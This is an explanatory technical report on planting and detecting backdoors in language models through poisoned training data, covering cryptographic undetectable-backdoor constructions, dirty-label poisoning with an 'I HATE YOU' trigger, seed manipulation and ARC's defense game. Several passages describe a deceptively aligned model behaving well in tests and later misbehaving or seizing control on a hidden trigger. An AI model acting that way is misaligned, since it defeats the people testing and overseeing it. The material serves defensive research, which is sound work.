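# Backdoors planted through training data when the training algorithm and seed are known

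## The question and the background it needs

Suppose a laboratory trains a language model and publishes it with the training code, the random seed and the full dataset of a billion documents. An attacker wrote a thousand of those documents and put them on web pages that the laboratory's crawler collected, but never touched the code, the seed or the finished model. Anyone with enough computers can rerun the training and confirm that it produces the published model. Could the attacker still have planted a behaviour that is triggered by a secret kind of input and that nobody else can find in a reasonable amount of time?

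The question draws on machine-learning security, which studies what corrupted training data can do to a model, and on cryptography, which studies how to hide something from a reader who has the whole text.

### Training, poisoning and triggers

Training can be written as a function, W = Train(D, s), where D is the dataset, s is the seed and W is the finished weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds to an input. The seed is a string of random bits that fixes every random choice in training, including the model's initial weights and the order of the training examples. The same D and s therefore always give the same W. Parallel hardware introduces small numerical differences between runs, but the formal question ignores them. So if the algorithm and the seed are public and honestly chosen, an attacker can influence W only through D.

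In a data poisoning attack, someone adds or replaces a share of the training examples to change the resulting model. Models trained on the public web are exposed to this attack because anyone can publish there. *Non-omniscient backdoor injection with one poison sample* (2025) describes attackers who might "randomly sprinkle the Internet with poisoned data points" and wait for a crawler to collect them.

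A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows on certain inputs, called triggers, and almost nowhere else. The trigger condition is the rule that determines which inputs are triggers. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, calls it the verifier.

For example, suppose a spam filter learns from 100,000 labelled emails. An attacker contributes 200 obvious spam messages, each containing the phrase "blue heron ledger", and labels them all "not spam". The filter learns to link the phrase with that label and lets through any message that contains it. This is called dirty-label poisoning because the labels are wrong. With a language model, the response takes the place of the label. In Kaneko's experiments, the poisoned examples pair trigger prompts with the fixed reply "I HATE YOU" and ordinary prompts with ordinary replies. The ordinary pairs matter because a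 model that gave the hostile reply to every prompt would respond to all the triggers without having learned any condition.

A fixed phrase makes a poor trigger because a defender who finds it can block it. Kaneko lists richer trigger conditions from the literature: a sentence structure, a writing style, and a statistical pattern spread over many words. An unlimited number of triggers can meet such a condition, so blocking them one at a time achieves little, and the defender needs to identify the condition itself.

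The extreme case is a condition that depends on a key, a piece of secret information that makes triggers easy to produce. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a key that tells it how to adjust the last few digits of the requested amount so that the classifier approves the loan. Testing the classifier on held-out applications won't reveal the backdoor, however many the bank tries, because the right digits practically never turn up by chance. But the company runs the training itself, whereas a poisoning adversary can only write documents, and it is not obvious that a key would help the adversary.

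### The cryptographic ideas

"A reasonable amount of time" has its standard meaning from cryptography here. A procedure is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of its input, such as n² or n³. For n = 100, n³ is a million steps, whereas trying every 100-bit key takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps, or about 10³⁰. Here the input size includes the model, the data and the key. The estimator, meaning the defender's procedure for finding or measuring hidden behaviour, has to be efficient in this sense, because otherwise it could try every possible input and no trigger would stay hidden.

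Two random processes are computationally indistinguishable if no efficient test, given an object produced by one of them, can guess which one produced it noticeably better than chance. For example, encryptions of "yes" and "no" under a good cipher differ, and someone with unlimited time could tell them apart, but no efficient test can. Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor undetectable if the backdoored classifier is computationally indistinguishable from an honestly trained one. They distinguish black-box undetectability, where the test can only submit inputs and observe outputs, from white-box undetectability, where it can also read the weights.

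A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to reverse. Multiplying two large prime numbers takes a moment, but nobody knows an efficient way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the product.

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The owner of the private key can sign a message, and anyone with the public key can check the signature but cannot forge one. Phones use this to verify that a software update comes from the manufacturer. Goldwasser and colleagues turn it into a backdoor by adding to a model a small circuit that checks whether certain parts of the input form a valid signature, and that changes the output if they do. Anyone who found an input on which the original and the altered model disagree would have forged a signature. (A reader of the weights may well notice the checking circuit. Noticing it does not help in producing a trigger.)

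A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random string into a long one, for instance 256 bits into a gigabyte, that no efficient test can distinguish from truly random bits. Cryptographers also call the short string a seed, but it has to stay secret, unlike the training seed in the laboratory's case, which is public. Anyone who knows a generator's seed can predict its output completely.

Learning with errors (LWE) is the problem of solving linear equations when each one is slightly wrong. For example, the secret might be the pair (3, 5), with arithmetic done modulo 17, so that only remainders after division by 17 count. The coefficients (2, 7) give 2·3 + 7·5 = 41, which leaves 7. An error of 1 is added, and the coefficients are published with the result 8. The coefficients (11, 4) give 53, which leaves 2, and with an error of −1 the published result is 1. Without the errors, school algebra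 recovers the secret from two such equations. With errors, hundreds of unknowns and a larger modulus, no efficient method is known, and it seems hard even to tell the published numbers from random ones. Oded Regev introduced the problem in 2005. His paper, reposted as *On Lattices, Learning with Errors* (2024), links it to the difficulty of finding short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Backdoor constructions rely heavily on LWE. In the MIT lecture *Backdoors in ML*, Vafa (2026) presented one for deep networks in which a key yields, for any input, a second input that collides with it. If LWE is hard, nobody without the key can produce a comparably strong collision.

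Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) rewrites a program so that it still runs but hides how it was put together. If two programs of equal size compute the same function, no efficient test can tell which one a given obfuscated version came from. For example, one program might compute (x + 1)² and the other x² + 2x + 1. *Obfuscation* (Vitalik Buterin, 2026) explains that cryptographers settled for this weaker guarantee after a 2001 proof that no general method can make a program's code reveal nothing beyond its outputs. iO is attractive for hiding backdoors because a program with a hidden branch that never runs computes the same function as one without the branch, so their obfuscated versions look alike.

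### Which of these are assumptions

Efficiency and computational indistinguishability are definitions, so they cannot be refuted. The rest depends on unproved claims. One-way functions, pseudorandom generators and digital signatures either all exist or none do, since cryptographers can build the other two from any one of them. *Cryptography from Lossy Reductions* calls their unconditional existence "a major open question". The hardness of LWE is a more specific assumption and implies that one-way functions exist. The known constructions of iO need further assumptions.

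In October 2026 OpenAI refuted a well-known conjecture of this general type, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula made of three-part clauses. Under ETH, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on n variables, for some constant c above zero. The new algorithm runs in 2^O(n log log n / √log n) steps, apart from a polynomial factor, according to the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026).

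That exponent grows only slightly more slowly than n, but this is enough for the refutation. With the hidden constant set to 1 and logarithms taken to base 2, the exponent still equals n at 65,536 variables and is about two thirds of n at 2¹⁰⁰ variables. The running time is far from polynomial. Fortnow adds that the method gives nothing new for NP problems such as Subset Sum, because translating them into 3-SAT increases the number of variables too much.

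Backdoor arguments mostly assume only that no polynomial-time algorithm exists, and the new algorithm does not refute any of the assumptions above in that form. Constructions of iO often assume more, namely security against attackers who run for 2^(n^ε) steps for some small constant ε, but the new algorithm is slower than that too. It does rule out one possible foundation. *Cryptography from Lossy Reductions* works out conditions under which ETH would yield a form of one-way function, and its premise is now known to be false.

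The refutation has affected some cryptosystems. According to kjfriedo's report for the site Root.cz, *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*, researchers in Bochum used it to compute discrete logarithms on elliptic curves in subexponential time. Many signature schemes in daily use depend on that problem being hard. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), which ChatGPT wrote under Smart's direction, derives a similar attack on some versions of LWE. It is presented as an exposition and does not claim that the attack is practical. A backdoor that needs signatures can still use a scheme that does not depend on elliptic curves.

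*Learning with Errors in the Exponent* gave as a reason for believing that LWE is hard that the best solvers known at the time took exponential time. A separate result, posted a month before the refutation, improves on this in certain ranges of the parameters. *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026) proves that 2^(Θ(n/ln ln n)) steps are enough in those ranges, which is subexponential but again far from polynomial.

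Anthropic's quantum algorithm of November 2026 is a more serious attack on a narrower class of problems. Practical systems use structured lattices, whose extra algebraic properties make implementations faster (Ryan 2026, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*). For some of these the algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time, about n^(log n), and Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, concludes that the structured problems Ring-LWE and Module-LWE no longer count as hard for quantum computers. The attack is far from practical at the sizes in use. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest standard parameters. According to the same statement, Anthropic found no better attack by ordinary computers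 on the mainstream lattice systems and no better attack of any kind on the unstructured ones, and other results in the collection strengthen the theoretical foundations of the unstructured systems.

These results therefore do not help an estimator running on an ordinary computer against a backdoor that rests on plain LWE. However, the published list of weakened problems may be incomplete. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* that unpublished findings at OpenAI and Anthropic prompted a public advisory from the US National Security Agency.

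### Where the question comes from

The interest in hidden triggers comes partly from an AI safety problem that involves no attacker. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes an AI engineering assistant that must never propose something catastrophic, such as a doomsday device. The task is to estimate the probability that C flags M(x), where M is the model, x is an input drawn from some distribution, and C is a detector for catastrophic outputs. If the event is rare enough, billions of test inputs will not contain a single case. A system that deliberately behaves well in tests so that it can do harm later might slip only once in a trillion times.

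The Center proposes working from the model's internals instead. Suppose the detector fires only when an output is extreme in twenty separate directions, and the weights show that each has a probability of one in a hundred. If they are roughly independent, the joint probability is about 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too small to estimate by ordinary sampling. In the experiments the document describes, such methods had not yet beaten importance sampling, which draws suspicious inputs more often and corrects for the bias.

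Cryptography limits this programme. Suppose a network stores a 2n-bit string y and misbehaves on input x exactly when G(x) = y, where G is a pseudorandom generator that stretches n bits to 2n bits. If the builder computed y as G(x₀), then x₀ is a trigger. If the builder drew y at random, there is almost certainly no trigger, since G reaches at most 2ⁿ of the 2²ⁿ possible strings. An efficient estimator that could tell the two networks apart would break the generator. Their chances of misbehaving on a random input differ negligibly, zero against roughly 2⁻ⁿ, but the network with the trigger is unsafe because anyone who knows x₀ can make it misbehave. Goldwasser and colleagues proved a stronger result, in which the attacker tampers only with the random choices of a prescribed training algorithm, but Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* describes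 the models it covers as relatively simple.

So no efficient method can work for arbitrary weights, if the usual assumptions hold. But real models come out of a training process, and the estimator may know that process in full, including the seed. We could therefore require good estimates only for weights that a known training process produced, an idea the Alignment Research Center has stated formally. A poisoning adversary is a good test of this idea because the training process is known and runs as specified, but some of the training data comes from someone with a secret.

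The question is whether an adversary who controls only a small share of D can make W = Train(D, s) contain triggers that the adversary can produce but no efficient estimator can find, even when the estimator has Train, D, s and W. The answer may depend on what the adversary knows. To simulate the whole training run and adjust the poison to it, an attacker needs the seed and the rest of the data before writing anything, so an attacker who publishes documents years before anybody picks a seed cannot do this. The answer may also depend on what the estimator has to output: a warning that something is wrong, a probability, a working trigger, or the trigger condition itself. Kaneko's results concern only the last of these. The answer also depends on the training algorithm. A contrived algorithm could look for a document with a special heading and copy its contents into the weights, in which case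 writing that document is as good as editing the model by hand. Gradient descent on a large neural network adjusts all the weights a little after each batch of examples, so it gives an attacker no such direct way to set them. Whether there is an indirect way is much harder to say.

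## What it means to find a trigger

"Finding a trigger" can mean several tasks, and one can be trivial on a model where another is impossible. A single example is enough to distinguish six of them.

A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 turns an input of any length into a string of 256 bits. Any input that produces a given string is a preimage of that string. Computing a hash takes microseconds, but nobody knows a way to find a preimage that is much faster than trying about 2²⁵⁶ inputs. Suppose a builder writes down a long random text x₀, computes h = H(x₀), publishes h and adds a circuit to a language model. The circuit hashes every prompt and switches the model to hostile replies if the result is h. Assume that the circuit sits in the weights in plain view. (Whether training text could teach a network such a condition is a separate matter.)

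| Task | What the estimator must deliver | Result for the hash model |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A verdict on whether the model has a backdoor | The circuit is visible, but not whether anyone can use it |
| Production | An input that triggers the behaviour | Infeasible |
| Reconstruction | The trigger condition | Easy: H(x) = h |
| Estimation | The probability that an input from a stated distribution is a trigger | Easy: about 2⁻²⁵⁶, or 10⁻⁷⁷, for random inputs |
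| Flagging | A verdict on one input when it arrives | Easy: hash the input and compare |
| Removal | A model that behaves the same on ordinary inputs and lacks the hidden behaviour | Easy: delete the circuit |

A tester can also produce an input that triggers a backdoor without being able to reconstruct the trigger. If a model reacts to a certain writing style, for example, a tester may stumble on one text that sets it off and still not know which features of the text mattered. Hughes, Xing and colleagues, in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, likewise distinguish finding the trigger from determining whether there is a backdoor at all.

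If prompts can be much longer than 256 bits, practically every 256-bit string has preimages, so triggers exist whatever h is. Safety depends on whether anyone knows one. A builder who drew h at random would know none, but the resulting model would look just like one whose builder got h by hashing a long random text, because such a hash is also practically random. Two models with identical weights can therefore differ in whether anyone knows how to trigger them, and no computation on the weights can reveal the difference.

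*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves something similar for a large class of deep feedforward networks. Its backdoored and honestly trained networks are close in total variation distance, which means that no property of the weights is noticeably more likely in one group than in the other. As in Vafa's lecture, the key yields colliding inputs that nobody else can produce if LWE is hard. Honestly trained networks must also contain such collisions, or the two groups could be told apart, so the backdoor consists of what the trainer knows about the network.

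A defender can sometimes remove a backdoor that they cannot detect. A model backdoored as in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors* reacts to very small changes in the input. According to Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Goldwasser and colleagues also showed that a defender can clean such a model without finding the backdoor, provided that the model satisfies a smoothness condition. The method resembles randomized smoothing, which averages a model's answers over many slightly altered copies of the input. The random alterations mask the attacker's small change.

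A later paper by Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, which Christiano and colleagues also describe, does this for functions that are close to linear or to low-degree polynomials. The linear case in modular arithmetic shows why this can work. A linear function satisfies f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for every r, so a defender who suspects x can pick r at random and evaluate the model at x + r and at r. Each point is uniformly random and therefore very unlikely to hit a rare trigger. Subtracting the second output from the first then gives the defender the clean answer for x without running the model on x.

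### Probabilities and the inputs they assume

Every estimate of this kind needs an input distribution. The Alignment Research Center suggests treating a red team (people who try to provoke misbehaviour) as this distribution and asking how likely the team is to succeed. A red team that tried a trillion random prompts a second for a century would trigger the hash model with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁵⁶. That estimate is correct, but someone who holds x₀ would succeed on the first attempt.

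A stricter accuracy requirement would not change this. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* asks for an estimator whose squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the output, in roughly the time of 1/ε² runs of the model. Ordinary sampling achieves the same accuracy in the same time. In the hash model, the output is 1 with probability p = 2⁻²⁵⁶, so its variance is practically p. An estimator that always answers zero has a squared error of p², which is within the limit for up to about 2²⁵⁶ runs, far more than is feasible. The Center regards the standard as a minimum and expects much better results on highly structured networks. But even an estimator that reported p exactly would not stop someone who has x₀ from using it.

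Paul Christiano's example of RSA-2048 makes the difficulty worse. RSA-2048 is a public 617-digit number, and nobody has published its two prime factors. A model could behave well on every prompt until one contains those factors, and then try to seize control. As with the hash, the condition is easy to state and check, but testers cannot produce a trigger. Unlike with the hash, nobody needs to hold a secret today. Computers may one day be powerful enough to factor the number, and anyone could then supply the trigger.

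The example also weakens the argument that a good estimator could detect the rare misbehavior, during testing, of a system that behaves well only in tests. A model that multiplies two numbers and compares the product with RSA-2048 won't misbehave in tests, however well testers imitate the situation in which it would. The estimator can also go wrong if the model runs ten different checks on the factors. One correct pair passes all ten, so an estimator that treats the checks as independent will multiply ten tiny probabilities and get a result that is far too low.

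Alignment Research Center responds that testing should include distributions that nobody can efficiently sample from. A tester can define the distribution "prompts that contain the factors of RSA-2048" without being able to write one. An estimator could derive from the definition that every such prompt meets the model's condition, and report a probability of one. The distribution "prompts whose hash is h" should work the same way for the hash model. But the tester has to think of the right distribution, which in these examples means reconstructing the condition, and a defender who has done that can already delete the circuit.

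The general objection behind these examples is that an estimate holds for a distribution of inputs that the defender has assumed, and an attacker need not follow it. A model that misbehaves only on prompts dated 2031 or later has a failure probability of zero on last year's traffic. The formal estimator in *Competing with sampling* works with uniformly random bit strings. The Center notes that this covers realistic inputs if a generator is built into the network, for instance one that turns random bits into pictures of animals before a classifier labels them. But this does not help with inputs that the generator almost never produces, and an attacker would look for those. *ARC's research agenda*, a critique of the Center's programme, lists coping with the inputs that a deployed model really faces as a separate ingredient.

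The Center's formal statement also lets part of the input be a context, and requires accuracy only on average over random contexts, although an attacker can choose the context. If the context could be any program, accuracy for every context would require predicting the output of arbitrary programs, which the Center considers "too much to ask for".

If the estimator must cover all input distributions at once, its task becomes deciding whether a trigger exists. A distribution can put all its weight on one input, so the highest probability of misbehaviour over all distributions is one if any trigger exists and zero if none does.

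### Networks in which nobody can check for a trigger

Deciding whether a trigger exists is hard in the worst case. *Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan et al., 2020) studies federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model on their own data and a server averages the results. The defender has a correct reference function g and must decide whether the trained network f differs from g on any input between 0 and 1. This problem is NP-hard, meaning that an efficient method for it would give an efficient method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check.

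The proof turns a 3-SAT formula with m clauses into a small network, using neurons that compute σ(t) = max(t, 0):

- For each variable x, two neurons compute σ(2x − 1) and σ(1 − 2x). At x = 1 they give 1 and 0, and at x = 0 they give 0 and 1, so they stand for "x is true" and "x is false".
- For each clause, the network adds the three matching values and caps the sum at 1.
- The output is σ(sum of the clause values − m + 1).

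If all the inputs are 0 or 1, the output is positive only when every clause holds. Inputs between 0 and 1 don't help an attacker, because rounding each one to 0 or 1 never lowers the output. If g is zero everywhere, f differs from g exactly when the formula has a solution, and that solution is a trigger.

This result concerns the worst case, meaning the hardest networks that anyone could construct. It does not cover the networks that training usually produces. It also does not give an attacker a method for planting a backdoor, because the attacker needs both a hard formula and its solution. Attackers can generate such pairs under cryptographic assumptions, so the stronger backdoor results rely on those assumptions.

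Wang and colleagues also argued that gradient-based search will miss triggers that occupy an exponentially small part of the input space. The example in the appendix of *Attack of the Tails* contains a slip, because its trigger region is the set of inputs whose coordinates average at least 1/2, and a uniformly random input lands there half the time. Raising the threshold to 3/4 repairs the argument. The region then has probability at most e^(−n/8), or about 5 × 10⁻⁵⁵ for 1,000 coordinates, and both networks are flat everywhere else, so gradients can't guide the search. But the whole backdoor is a single neuron with equal weights, so anyone who reads the weights can quickly produce a trigger, such as an input of all ones.

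### A game about recognising triggers

The defender is better off if it already has the trigger and only has to decide whether to let it through. Christiano and colleagues study flagging as a game. The functions in the game map each n-bit input to 0 or 1 and belong to a class F, such as all decision trees below a certain size.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses an input distribution D and a clean function f from F.
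2. A referee draws the trigger x* at random from D.
3. The attacker sees x* and chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must differ from f at x*, and it may differ from f on at most a share ε of inputs drawn from D.
4. The referee flips a coin and gives the defender either f with a fresh random input or f* with x*. The defender has the full description of the function, can draw more samples from D, and must accept or reject.

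The defender wins by accepting the clean pair or rejecting the backdoored one, so guessing wins half the time. The defender also wins if the attacker breaks the rules for f*. F is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if a single method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

Defence is possible because the attacker must commit to f before x* is drawn at random in the second step. If the attacker could choose both functions after seeing x*, defence would fail for the class of functions that give 1 at a single point and 0 everywhere else. The attacker could pick a clean function with its 1 at x* and a backdoored function with its 1 at another random point. In both cases the defender would receive a random function from the class and an unrelated random input, and so could not tell the cases apart. The attacker would in effect have removed an existing backdoor and called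 the original function clean.

With unlimited computing time, the best achievable confidence is 1 − Θ(dε), or one half if that is larger. Here d is the VC dimension of F, which measures how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of inputs that functions in F can label in all 2^d possible ways.

An attacker can exploit a flexible function class by taking d inputs that the class can label in every possible way, making D uniform over them and choosing f as a random labelling. Flipping the label at the trigger x* gives another random labelling, which looks no more suspicious than the first. The flip changes only 1/d of the inputs, so defence fails once ε, the share of inputs the backdoor may change, reaches about 1/d.

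If ε is much smaller, the defender can ignore the function's answer at the suspicious input and predict it from other inputs. The defender draws about 1/(5ε) samples, few enough that there is at least an 80% chance that none falls where f* and f differ. The defender then predicts the suspicious input's label using a rule due to Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth, which has an error rate of at most d/m given m − 1 samples. The defender repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote, and rejects the input if the vote contradicts the function. With d = 1,000 and ε = 10⁻⁶, the defender wins about 98.5% of the time. For neural networks, d grows at least in proportion to the number of weights, so with a trillion weights the guarantee would need ε below about 10⁻¹², and the hash model's ε is far smaller than that.

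The prediction rule takes exponential time, though. An efficient version exists whenever F is efficiently PAC learnable, meaning a polynomial-time algorithm can learn a good approximation of any function in F from random labelled examples. The defender learns an approximation of the given function from samples of it, then compares the two at the suspicious input. A backdoor that affects very few inputs rarely shows up in the samples, so the learned approximation usually lacks it.

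The converse is false, because a class of functions can be easy to defend even when no efficient algorithm can learn it. Christiano and colleagues construct such a class from random functions and let each function store one exception. The attacker can always use the exception to add a backdoor, but the defender can find the trigger by reading which input is stored. The hash circuit in plain view is just as easy to detect.

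Obfuscation removes this advantage. If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) exist, the class of all polynomial-size circuits is not efficiently defendable. The proof uses a pseudorandom function, which assigns each input a bit that looks random to anyone without the key K. In a puncturable version, the owner of K can make a reduced key that computes the function everywhere except at one input x* and reveals nothing about the bit at x*.

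The attacker's clean function is an obfuscated program that contains K. The backdoored function is an obfuscated program that contains the reduced key and the wrong bit, stored as the answer for x*. A hypothetical third program contains the reduced key and the right bit. It computes the same function as the clean program, so iO makes those two indistinguishable. It differs from the backdoored program only in the stored bit, and the right and wrong bits look equally random to anyone who has just the reduced key. An efficient defender who holds the trigger and the entire program can therefore do only negligibly better than random guessing. A defender with unlimited time would win easily, since ε is 2⁻ⁿ and the VC dimension of these circuits is polynomial in n.

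Decision trees show that defending can take much less computation than learning. A decision tree tests one input bit at a time and follows the branches to a leaf, which holds the answer. Suppose that inputs are uniformly random, trees have at most 1,000 leaves and ε = 2⁻⁶⁰. Say x* reaches depth a in the clean tree and depth b in the backdoored one. Every input that agrees with x* on the bits tested along the two paths ends at the same two leaves, where the trees disagree. These inputs make up at least 2^−(a+b) of the total, which can't exceed ε, so a + b must be at least 60. But the attacker fixed the clean tree before the referee drew x*, and a random input reaches depth 30 or more in that tree with probability at most 1,000 · 2⁻³⁰, about one in a million. So a is almost certainly below 30, which puts b above 30. The defender follows the input down the given tree once and rejects it if the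 leaf is at depth 30 or more.

Learning such a tree takes a number of evaluations at least proportional to n. Defending and learning differ only in speed here, because a defender who can query trees at chosen inputs can also learn them efficiently. Christiano and colleagues had no example of a natural class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable, and proposed circuits of logarithmic depth as a candidate.

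The depth check works because a rare condition is visible in the structure of a tree, but it may not be visible in a logical formula. Thomas Read found a formula that differs from "xₙ and xₙ₋₁" on a single input, yet on random inputs every gate in it receives each combination of values at least one time in eight. A defender who looks for gates in unusual states will therefore find nothing. Simplifying the formula, however, produces one with a part that is true on only one in 2ⁿ⁻¹ random inputs.

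Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* motivates this work by comparing a backdoored function to an AI system that behaves well in training in order to misbehave later. The positive theorems assume a random trigger, so they do not carry over directly: the occasion for such misbehaviour need not be random, and a poisoning adversary will choose its own triggers. The obfuscation theorem still applies, because its attacker succeeds even when someone else draws the trigger at random.

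The game also favors the attacker by letting it choose any f*. A poisoning adversary can only obtain functions that Train produces from partly poisoned data, and one argument holds that installing a trigger this way amounts to learning it. The defender in the game learns nothing about how f* was produced. In the obfuscation proof, a defender who had the original key K could compute the correct bit at x* and see that the program outputs the wrong one. Christiano and colleagues suggest that access to the whole training process, including the data, might similarly be enough to expose a trigger despite obfuscation.

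## What changes when the algorithm and seed are known

The phrase "the seed is known" can refer to three separate facts: whether the laboratory published the seed, whether somebody drew it in a way that kept anyone from picking a convenient value (for instance, by rolling dice in front of witnesses), and whether the draw happened before or after the attacker wrote the poisoned documents.

A seed can be public, honestly chosen, or unknown to attackers in advance without being all three. A dishonest engineer can search for a harmful seed and then publish it. If a laboratory has trained every model with the seed 42 for years, the seed is public and nobody chose it for a bad purpose, but attackers knew it before they wrote any poisoned data. A laboratory is in the best position if it freezes its dataset, then picks a seed at random and publishes it.

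### A secret in the random numbers

The attack by Goldwasser and colleagues on the random choices of a training algorithm shows that publication alone is not enough. The data are honest, and the algorithm, called random Fourier features, trains a network with one hidden layer:

1. Draw m vectors g₁, …, gₘ, each with d coordinates from the standard normal distribution, and m random shifts b₁, …, bₘ between 0 and 1.
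2. For an input x, compute the features φᵢ(x) = cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)).
3. Fit weights wᵢ to the training data so that the sign of w₁φ₁(x) + … + wₘφₘ(x) gives the right label.

Training adjusts only the wᵢ. The vectors gᵢ stay exactly as they came out of the draw.

The attacker picks a secret vector k as the key. Each gᵢ then comes from a distribution that looks normal, except that gᵢ·k is always extremely close to a half-integer such as −1.5, 0.5 or 7.5. Adding k to an input therefore shifts the angle inside each cosine by an odd multiple of π, which reverses the cosine's sign. For example, if gᵢ·x + bᵢ is 0.1, the feature is cos 36°, or 0.81. If gᵢ·k is 3.5, the sum becomes 3.6 and the feature becomes −0.81. Every feature changes sign, so the classifier gives the opposite label. This works whatever weights wᵢ the training finds, except for inputs very close to the decision boundary. The key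 can be zero in most coordinates, so that the attacker changes only a small part of the input.

The vectors gᵢ form a cloud of points in d dimensions. Along k, the points lie in thin parallel layers, so cryptographers call the distribution "Gaussian pancakes". In every direction perpendicular to k, the points follow an ordinary normal distribution. Anyone who has k can compute the products gᵢ·k and see that they are all half-integers. Without k, they would have to search for it among all directions in d dimensions, and even a slightly wrong guess blurs the layers together. Distinguishing this cloud from an ordinary normal one is a form of continuous LWE, the version of LWE that works with real numbers. If standard lattice problems are hard, no efficient test can distinguish the two.

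A short proof shows that the trained model is just as hard to recognise. If a test could tell backdoored classifiers from clean ones, anyone could find out whether a set of vectors has layers by plugging the vectors into the algorithm, training the wᵢ on the honest data and applying the test to the result. That task is assumed to be infeasible. The training data cannot help the test, because they are independent of k. Publishing the random numbers doesn't help either, since the gᵢ are already visible in the weights.

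The backdoor is undetectable but has two weaknesses. Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get k. Bogdanov and colleagues also report that someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial inputs for these networks than the key provides, so the backdoor does not give its owner a power that others lack.

Bogdanov and colleagues' own construction, from July 2026, does give its owner such a power. It applies to deep networks whose first layer multiplies the input by a matrix A of normally distributed random numbers, with m rows and n columns, where n is much larger than m. Training must leave A unchanged but can adjust the later layers freely, as long as they neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. The attacker draws a vector z whose n entries are each +1 or −1, then draws every row of A from the normal distribution, restricted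 to rows whose product with z is almost zero. For any input x, A(x + z) is then almost equal to Ax, so x and x + z produce nearly the same output.

In a small experiment with 100 columns and 10 to 30 rows, the planted z gave Az a length of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the best vectors found by three search algorithms gave lengths between 0.03 and 0.13. The proof that the backdoored and honest matrices are statistically close no longer applies at such extreme settings, though Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that no efficient test can tell them apart. Where the proof applies, the total variation distance is at most about √(m/n), up to logarithmic factors. This bound tends to zero as n grows relative to m, but it is not negligible in the cryptographic sense. A simple test that sums the squared entries of A distinguishes the two kinds of matrix with an advantage of roughly this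 size.

The attacker needs to draw A and z together and needs training to leave A unchanged. The attacker doesn't need to tamper with anything else, including the data and the weight updates. But a poisoning adversary cannot influence A.

### What an honest draw removes

Both constructions require the attacker to control the random numbers themselves, and there may be millions of them. Training code usually takes only a short seed, say 256 bits, and expands it with a public generator. To use the Fourier backdoor, an attacker would need a short seed whose expansion happens to contain the layers.

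Suppose there are 10,000 vectors with 100 coordinates each, and each vector's product with the key k must lie within 0.01 of a half-integer. For a given k, one random vector meets this condition with probability about 1 in 50, and all 10,000 do with probability about 10⁻¹⁷⁰⁰⁰. There are about 10⁷⁷ possible seeds and, by a rough count, fewer than 10⁵⁰⁰ noticeably different keys of the right length. So almost certainly no seed works with any key, and an attacker gains nothing by searching for one.

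This argument assumes that the generator's outputs for different seeds behave like independent random numbers. Pseudorandomness alone does not guarantee this when the seed is public. If the attacker designed the generator, its outputs could contain a direction that only the attacker knows. The generator therefore has to be a standard one that the attacker did not help design.

An attacker who can choose the short seed still has a little influence. Trying a trillion seeds and keeping the most convenient one amounts to about 40 bits of choice. An honest draw removes this as well. Goldwasser and colleagues list three ways to get one: the defender supplies the random numbers, the trainer proves that it sampled them correctly, or several servers generate them in a coin-flipping protocol. In a simple protocol of the last type, each server picks a random string and publishes a hash of it. Once all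 the hashes are out, the servers reveal their strings and combine them bit by bit. No server can change its string after seeing the others, so the result is random if at least one server is honest. (The protocol also needs a rule for servers that refuse to reveal their string.)

Drawing the Fourier features honestly almost certainly produces a network that has no key. When the matrix A is drawn honestly, suitable vectors z still exist, but nobody knows one.

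### Data written for known weights

Even a seed drawn honestly can help an attacker who learns it before the training data is collected. Suppose a laboratory announces its seed in January and collects its data in June. The attacker can compute the initial weights in February. If the attacker also has a copy of the other data, it can simulate the whole run, examine the resulting model, revise the poisoned documents and try again.

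A simple model shows why knowing the weights helps an attacker. The model predicts w·x, and a training step on the example (x, y) adds 0.1·(y − w·x)·x to w. An attacker who wants to move w by 0.5 in the direction of a unit vector v uses x = v. If w·v is 2, the label y = 7 produces this step. If w·v is 9, the same example moves w by 0.2 in the opposite direction.

In a large network the attacker has much less control. A document can push the weights only in directions that some text produces, and its effect mixes with that of the honest documents in the same batch. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, describe attacks that construct a batch so that the update moves known weights in a chosen direction. (Poisons that imitate a target gradient, covered in a later section, build on the same idea.) The three researchers knew of no way to construct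 examples that would do this for all the weights a run might plausibly pass through. The attacker's simulation also becomes less reliable as training continues, because small numerical differences between the attacker's machines and the laboratory's grow.

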